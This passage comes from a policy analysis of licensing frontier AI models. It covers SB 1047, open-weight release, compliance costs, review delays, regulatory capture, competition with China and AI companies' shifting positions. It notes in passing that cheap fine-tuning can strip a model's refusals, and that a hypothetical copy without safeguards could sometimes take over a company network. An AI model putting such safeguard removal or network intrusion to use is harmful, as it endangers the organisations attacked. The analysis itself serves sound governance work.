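| Harms that do not count | Those not significantly harder to cause without the model | Those caused by publicly accessible information | Those caused by information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere |
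| Outside audit | Optional accreditation of auditors | Certificate needed before use or release, from 2028 | Yearly audit, from 2026 |

Open-source developers feared that the shutdown duty would require a kill switch in every downloaded copy, which would have made publication impossible. The final wording removed that danger by limiting the duty to models the developer controls, but this also meant the duty did not cover published weights. Northmere could have obeyed an order to shut down its own servers while thousands of other people kept running the model.

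The fine-tuning rule was harder to repair. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of every version below the line, because very little training can change a model. It cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. For Northmere's one-trillion-parameter model, the formula C = 6ND gives

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^5) = 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP

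The bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations is 25 million times the compute used to remove the model's refusals, so a person who removed them would have been far from becoming the model's legal developer.

The final bill dealt with this in two ways. It required "reasonable care" instead of the "reasonable assurance" in earlier versions, so a developer did not have to guarantee what strangers would do. Read literally, it also counted a fine-tuned copy as a version of the original only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which excluded nearly all the cheap modifications that make open weights risky. Northmere would still have had to explain, before training began, how its tests accounted for people removing the safeguards. That duty was probably the most useful part of the bill for open weights, because it applied while the developer could still decide not to publish.

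A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean W. Ball makes anyone who fine-tunes a model the developer of the modified version. This rule is fairer to the original company and gives a business that adapts a model a reason to test it. But the rule deters only people a court can find, and unless the law exempts small changes, it could impose a developer's duties on a student who fine-tunes a model for a class project.

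The early June version also contained a marginal-risk test. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, an ability counted as hazardous only if it made a listed harm significantly easier to cause. The Assembly committee objected that the bill might not cover a robot that stabbed people, because its maker could have used a knife instead. The committee's amendment limited the exception to information available elsewhere. This resolved the objection but made the test much narrower, because a model can help an attacker work faster without adding to what is publicly known.

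Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Opponents included the state's Chamber of Commerce, the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress, and well-known researchers such as Fei-Fei Li and Meta's Yann LeCun. OpenAI also opposed it, as Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, so the opposition extended beyond companies that depended on open weights. The legislature passed the bill by wide margins in August 2024.

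Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

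Newsom's veto message does not mention open weights, though they dominated much of the public argument. His point about smaller models has held up well, because developers have since reached the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP. His point about high-risk settings is weaker. It makes sense for a model that helps a bank decide on loans, but someone planning a cyberattack does not register as a high-risk user. California's SB 53, enacted the following year, kept the 10^26 threshold that Newsom had criticized and left out the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

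### What a domestic license achieves when weights come from abroad

In 2024 an American state could plausibly expect to regulate most of the leading open-weight developers, since Meta was in California. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and they trailed the strongest closed models by some months. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls Chinese labs the global default for developers who want a model they can download and modify.

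If Northmere's model is no better than one that anybody can download from China, refusing Northmere a license to publish it would achieve almost nothing. Attackers would use the Chinese model, and American users would lose a domestic alternative. According to Masnick, in July the Trump administration considered banning Chinese weights. Such a ban would mainly stop law-abiding companies, because a criminal needs only one copy.

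If Northmere's model is well ahead of anything people can download, the refusal keeps its new abilities out of general circulation until a foreign developer matches them and publishes. The refusal may also lengthen that period, since a published American model would give every foreign developer a better starting point. Distillation shortens it, because foreign developers can train on answers from the hosted version. A license can therefore give the rest of the world some warning, but it can't keep an ability out of circulation permanently.

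The value of that warning depends on what people do with it. Suppose a new model can exploit a common software flaw, and each week organizations repair 10 percent of the systems that remain vulnerable. The share still exposed after *w* weeks is

0.9^w

which is 66 percent after four weeks, 25 percent after 13 and 6 percent after 26. A delay of three to six months would be worth a great deal here, provided defenders had the model in the meantime. It would be worth much less if hospitals and water companies never repaired their older systems, or if the danger were a pathogen, because new vaccines usually take longer than that to develop and distribute.

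Congress has so far been at least as interested in promoting American open models as in restricting them. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would encourage adoption of American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers in December to preserve access to open weights, citing lower costs across many industries. These aims conflict with a license that covers every model above a compute threshold, but not with one that applies only to models more capable than the best downloadable ones.

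### Exemptions, staged release and tests without safeguards

The simplest concession is to exempt open models below a threshold. The EU exempts open-source models without systemic risk, and it also fully or partially exempts research models, according to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025). An exemption protects universities and small companies from paperwork. But if the threshold is a fixed amount of compute, the exemption will cover more capable models every year.

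A line that moves with the best downloadable model would fit the problem better. Officials would test that model regularly, and a developer could publish anything that did no better on the dangerous tasks. Officials would thus judge each new model by its marginal risk. If they never approved a domestic model above the line, only foreign releases could raise it, and domestic developers could not push it up in small steps. The main drawback is that a reckless developer in one country would set the standard everywhere else.

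The Manhattan Institute proposes a legal safe harbor for American open weights. Developers would have more reason to publish if they did not fear lawsuits over copies they can't control. But people harmed by a modified model might then be able to sue only the person who misused it, so a safe harbor should at least depend on serious testing before publication.

A staged release leaves the irreversible step, publishing the weights, until last. Northmere could give the model to vetted security firms first, then sell hosted access to the public, and publish the weights six months later if no serious danger had appeared. In the earlier example, withdrawing a hosted model after three months cut the expected loss from $1.2 billion to $150 million, and staging would bring the same saving for any danger that appeared within the six months. It would not reveal dangers that appear only when people modify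 the weights, which hosted customers cannot do. A six-month wait could also leave the model out of date by the time researchers got it.

Testing that assumes users will remove the safeguards covers that gap. The evaluator fine-tunes the model as an attacker with a realistic budget would, then tests the result. In the 30-day review described earlier, Northmere's filter stopped nearly all attacks, but the copy without safeguards could sometimes take over a company network. A regulator could reasonably license the hosted version because of the filter. But only the results from the copy without safeguards are relevant to open weights, so the same regulator could refuse to let Northmere publish the weights.

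Open-weight developers can fairly object that this standard may rule out publishing any model near the frontier, since a model that can repair software can usually attack it too. Safeguards that survive fine-tuning would ease the conflict. CFG, a European think tank, calls for sustained investment in tamper-resistant models and in methods for making models unlearn dangerous knowledge, along with restricted access to frontier models. Until such safeguards work reliably, an evaluator has to assume that someone will eventually find a way to use every capability the model has.

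## Objections from industry: cost, delay, incumbents and foreign competition

A company that sells access from its own servers can meet license conditions that an open-weight developer cannot, so it objects mainly to the cost. Trade groups and investors argue that compliance is too expensive, that reviews delay products, that licenses protect the largest companies, and that foreign rivals will keep developing frontier AI regardless. The leading developers disagree about much of this, and some have changed position more than once since 2023.

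### Compliance cost

The cost objection assumes that a license would create a lot of new work, and that this work would be expensive compared with training. The most useful official figure is the Commerce Department's estimate that its 2024 draft reporting rule would take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calculates that this is 333 hours per company. At the $100.61 an hour that a California cost study allowed for lawyers, each company would pay about $33,500 a year.

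Three trade groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, told the department that its estimate was much too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company guessed $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers, and their first-year estimates ran from 280 to 1,140 hours, which mostly shows how uncertain the figure is. He cites a 2018 federal review that found one government paperwork estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

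A license would add the cost of testing. If computing prices have kept falling at their earlier rate, the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP now cost about $35 million, half of Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate. The table compares several expenses with that figure. The third row assumes that 20 testers work for 30 days at $500,000 a year each. The last row divides $100 million among 24 reviews. According to Khan, a House draft implied that amount per year for CAISI, the government's testing center.

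| Expense | Amount | Share of a $35 million run |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting, at the official number of hours | $33,500 a year | 0.1 percent |
| Reporting, at the highest outside guess | $815,500 a year | 2.3 percent |
| A 30-day review by 20 testers | $820,000 | 2.3 percent |
| One twenty-fourth of CAISI's budget | $4.2 million | 12 percent |

Even if developers paid for everything CAISI does, they would be charged about an eighth of the cost of the final training run, which is only part of the cost of developing a model. The table leaves out some larger costs, such as guarding the weights against a foreign intelligence service or retraining a model that fails its tests. Developers would pay for some of that security anyway, because the weights are among their most valuable property.

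Existing laws require much less than a license would. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the state's frontier law, calls its approach "very light-touch". Legislators addressed opponents' concerns by removing independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In Europe, the safety chapter of the voluntary code is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. Cost is therefore a weak reason for a frontier developer to oppose these laws, though it would be a better reason to oppose a license that required a full review of every minor update or separate reviews by several governments.

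### What a review costs in time

AI companies replace their leading models quickly. OpenAI published the system cards for GPT-6 Astra and its successor 75 days apart. A 30-day review would take up 40 percent of that interval, and a 90-day review would still be under way when the next model was ready.

How much a licensing delay slows development depends on whether the company can keep training while it waits. Under a license to release, the hypothetical developer Northmere can train its next model while evaluators examine the last one. Its models would reach customers a month late, but just as often as before. A license to train could do more damage. If each generation takes six months and Northmere has to wait another three for permission to start the next, it will produce four generations in three years instead of six, and the gap will keep growing.

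Lengthening reviews from 30 to 90 days would also increase the number of testers the government needs from the 40 estimated earlier to about 120.

The lost sales could easily exceed the cost of compliance. Suppose Northmere's new model would add $10 million a month in revenue. A 30-day review would cost the company up to $10 million and a 90-day review up to $30 million. If its rivals have to wait too, Northmere will probably keep its existing customers, since they have nothing newer to switch to. If officials hold back only Northmere, it may lose those customers as well. A rule that treats all developers alike is therefore cheaper for each of them than case-by-case decisions like the one that delayed GPT-5.6 for 13 days.

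Delay can also hurt people who need a new model for defense. Suppose attackers already have a tool that can break into 1,000 systems, and defenders with the new model could repair 10 percent of the remaining systems each week. If they start at once, the total exposure is

1,000 / 0.1 = 10,000 system-weeks

Each week of waiting adds another 1,000 system-weeks, so a 30-day review adds about 4,300. A 90-day review adds about 12,900, which more than doubles the total.

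This loss occurs only if attackers already have a comparable tool. If the new model would be the first to find these flaws, holding it back delays the attackers too. Regulators can also give defenders access during the review, as the US government's voluntary process does for selected partners. That helps large banks and software companies most. A small hospital is unlikely to be selected, so it must wait for the public release or rely on its suppliers to fix their products.

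OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would limit the number of reviews by setting thresholds for when a new version needs another one. The rule for missed deadlines matters as much as the length of the review. Under the blueprint, a model would be released automatically if its review missed the deadline, which would make reviews weakest when the testers were busiest. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. With one extension of 15 days, for example, Northmere would wait at most 45 days, and the regulator would have more time to finish. A short review with a firm limit seems acceptable. A routine 90-day review is much harder to justify, though a regulator might reasonably take that long over a model that had already failed a serious test.

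### Do licenses protect incumbents?

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licenses of companies that broke safety standards. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading for regulation before. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, included licensing in the framework they published that September.

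Others suspected that OpenAI wanted to keep new competitors out of the market. IBM's witness at the same hearing asked for rules on risky uses instead of a new agency. In June 2023 the venture investor Marc Andreessen argued that some AI executives stood to profit from a cartel of government-approved suppliers, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. Economists call the general problem regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

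In *Governance of superintelligence*, posted the same month as the hearing, OpenAI's leaders warned against applying standards such as licensing to technology far below the level that worried them. This answers the charge that they wanted to burden every small developer, but it doesn't refute the capture argument, because a start-up threatens OpenAI only as it approaches the frontier, where it would need the license. Khan makes the same point about OpenAI's 2026 blueprint, which promises not to lock in today's industry structure but, in Khan's words, sets up a "tollbooth" for start-ups entering the top tier.

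Fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a newcomer's revenue. If testing and paperwork cost $2 million a year, that is 5 percent of Northmere's $40 million revenue, but only 0.01 percent for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

A high compute threshold spares small companies at first because they can't afford to cross it. If the price of computing keeps halving every 2.1 years, however, the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP will cost

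$70 million × 0.5^(t / 2.1)

where t is the number of years since 2024. That is about $10 million in 2030 and $2.6 million in 2034. At the EU's threshold of 10^25 the figures are about $1 million and $260,000, which many small companies and some university departments could pay.

Raising the threshold would exempt small developers again, but their models would not be weak by today's standards. If training methods keep improving threefold a year, 10^26 FLOP in 2030 will achieve what would have taken about 730 times as much compute in 2024. A regulator should not exempt such a model just because its developer is small.

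Legislators have mostly used revenue tests to limit the burden on small companies. California and New York reserve their heavier duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and New York also exempts universities' academic research, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). California first set the revenue threshold at $100 million but raised it after objections. These laws are therefore unlikely to be keeping small companies out of the market.

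In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) suggests a test that would also cover a rich company with few customers. It would apply to developers that have a model above 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Northmere would be exempt from California's heavier duties but would fall under Anthropic's rule in any year when it spent more than $1 billion on that research and development. A start-up with a cheap but dangerous model would be exempt from both. Anthropic says a capability threshold may make sense if the compute needed for such models falls.

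Large companies could also gain control of the rules by shaping the tests. Khan thinks this influence could last longer than anything in the statute, because whoever defines a benchmark for dangerous AI decides in practice which models count as dangerous. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its measures of automated AI research together with developers and rely partly on figures they supply. CAISI needs their help because they employ most of the experts, but it could publish its methods, have outsiders check them and decide the final wording itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked Senate leaders in September to ensure that the government, not AI companies, sets binding standards.

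OpenAI's later conduct complicates the accusation against Altman. In May 2025, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. If a license simply benefited incumbents, OpenAI should have kept asking for one. But OpenAI had a clear lead in 2023 and strong competitors two years later, so a release license would have hindered it more by then. Motives are hard to establish, and a legislator can judge a proposal without knowing them. A license is much less likely to protect incumbents if its cost rises with revenue, an independent body writes the tests and a newcomer gets a decision as quickly as Google does.

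### Competition from abroad

The argument from foreign competition needs three premises: a license would slow American developers, developers elsewhere (mainly in China) would not slow down, and the harm from losing the lead would exceed the benefit of the license. Suppose a license cuts the chance that an American model causes a catastrophe from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, but raises the chance that China takes the lead from 20 percent to 21 percent. The license is then worthwhile if

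0.005 × C > 0.01 × D

where C is the harm from the catastrophe and D is the harm from losing the lead. In other words, the catastrophe must be more than twice as bad. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but many people who debate this leave out one side of the comparison.

The first premise depends heavily on the type of license. A 30-day review before release would shorten a six-month lead in public products to five months but leave the developer's lead in the laboratory unchanged. It would also delay foreign companies that train their own models on the answers of American ones, since they can't start until the American model is released. A slow license to train would reduce the laboratory lead too, so the competition argument is much stronger against it.

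Chinese developers also face an approval process. Since 2023, China has required public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register before deployment. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, explains that regulators began to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its agreement with "core socialist values". Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, presents this as a warning that registration can turn into political control, but it also shows that a country can require approval and still compete. There is no evidence here that Chinese officials test for loss of control, and a rule about public services in China may do little about weights that Chinese companies publish for use elsewhere.

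Export controls on chips are the main way for the United States to preserve its lead while its own companies wait for review. OpenAI's blueprint calls for stronger controls and describes an advantage in computing power as a "frontier safety strategy". Nvidia chips are smuggled to China despite the controls, but the controls can still work, because a developer that has to smuggle its chips pays more and gets fewer. The American government has also approved limited sales of Nvidia chips to China, which is inconsistent with the controls and could well do more to shrink the American lead than a month of testing.

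An agreement with China would remove much of the objection about foreign competition, but a broad one looks unlikely for now because President Trump has rejected global regulation of AI and each country would need to check what the other was doing in its data centers. A narrower deal is more plausible. The two governments could report large training runs and serious accidents to each other, or agree to test for the same few dangers before release. Both have reasons to keep biological weapons out of terrorists' hands, and neither gains from being first to build a model it can't control.

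Rival countries share an interest in avoiding loss of control, because a country that rushes to build an uncontrollable model may harm itself as much as its rival. The foreign competition objection is therefore weak for that risk, though it is strong when the worry is that a rival will use a controllable model for military or economic advantage.

### How the companies' positions have moved

By September 2026 the chief executives of several leading developers, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and xAI's Elon Musk, were asking for more oversight. President Trump led the opposition and dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Trade groups have often been more hostile to regulation than the leading developers. Anthropic supported SB 53, for example, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group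 and the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

A bill without a licensing requirement can still draw opposition. The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, would have required disclosure and audits instead of government approval, and would have overridden state rules on frontier model development for three years, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed it.

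OpenAI moved away from licensing and has since moved partly back towards it. Its *AI progress and recommendations* proposed that leading developers agree on shared safety principles, comparing the process to the creation of building codes. The June 2026 blueprint went further by making government evaluation mandatory, though without a power to block a release. It also proposed a civilian evaluator, whereas the White House had put the National Security Agency in charge, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). In September, OpenAI backed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, its first support for a federal mandate of that kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. By early December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were calling for standards to keep people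 in control, Hashim and colleagues reported.

Anthropic has moved toward supporting stricter rules. *The need for transparency in frontier AI* asked mainly for disclosure by the largest developers. By June 2026, the company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called transparency alone insufficient and supported giving the government legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. This is still not a license. Under one option in the framework, the agency could not act on its own assessment of a model's risk, only on listed violations such as a missing evaluation or an independent evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance.

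| Company or group | Recent position | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mandatory tests and audits, no government veto, one federal law in place of state frontier laws | Releases models often and would gain from a single set of rules |
| Anthropic | Independent evaluation and a power to block dangerous models | Sells itself as the careful developer and publishes no weights, so strict rules may hurt it less than rivals |
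| Google | Signed the EU's code and the White House's voluntary commitment of September 2026 | Can easily pay for compliance, but has many products that a review could delay |
| Meta | Signed the White House commitment but refused the EU's code | Has published model weights, which it could not recall if it lost a license |
| Nvidia | Signed the White House commitment and organized the July letter in favor of open weights | Sells more chips when more companies train and run models, and loses sales to export controls |
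| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | Opposed SB 1047 and has helped pay for political campaigns against strict state laws | Owns stakes in start-ups that use open models or may one day reach the frontier |

These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they help explain what each company leaves out. For example, Nvidia has little reason to emphasize the benefits of export controls, or Anthropic those of open weights.

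Apart from the power to block a model, OpenAI and Anthropic disagree most sharply over state laws. OpenAI wants Congress to override state frontier laws once a comprehensive federal law is in place. Anthropic would allow that only if the federal law were at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and would leave states free to regulate other matters, such as child safety. Khan warns that Congress could easily override state rules years before CAISI had the tests and staff to replace them. During that gap, developers would have lower costs and fewer delays, but neither the states nor the federal government would effectively oversee the most dangerous models.
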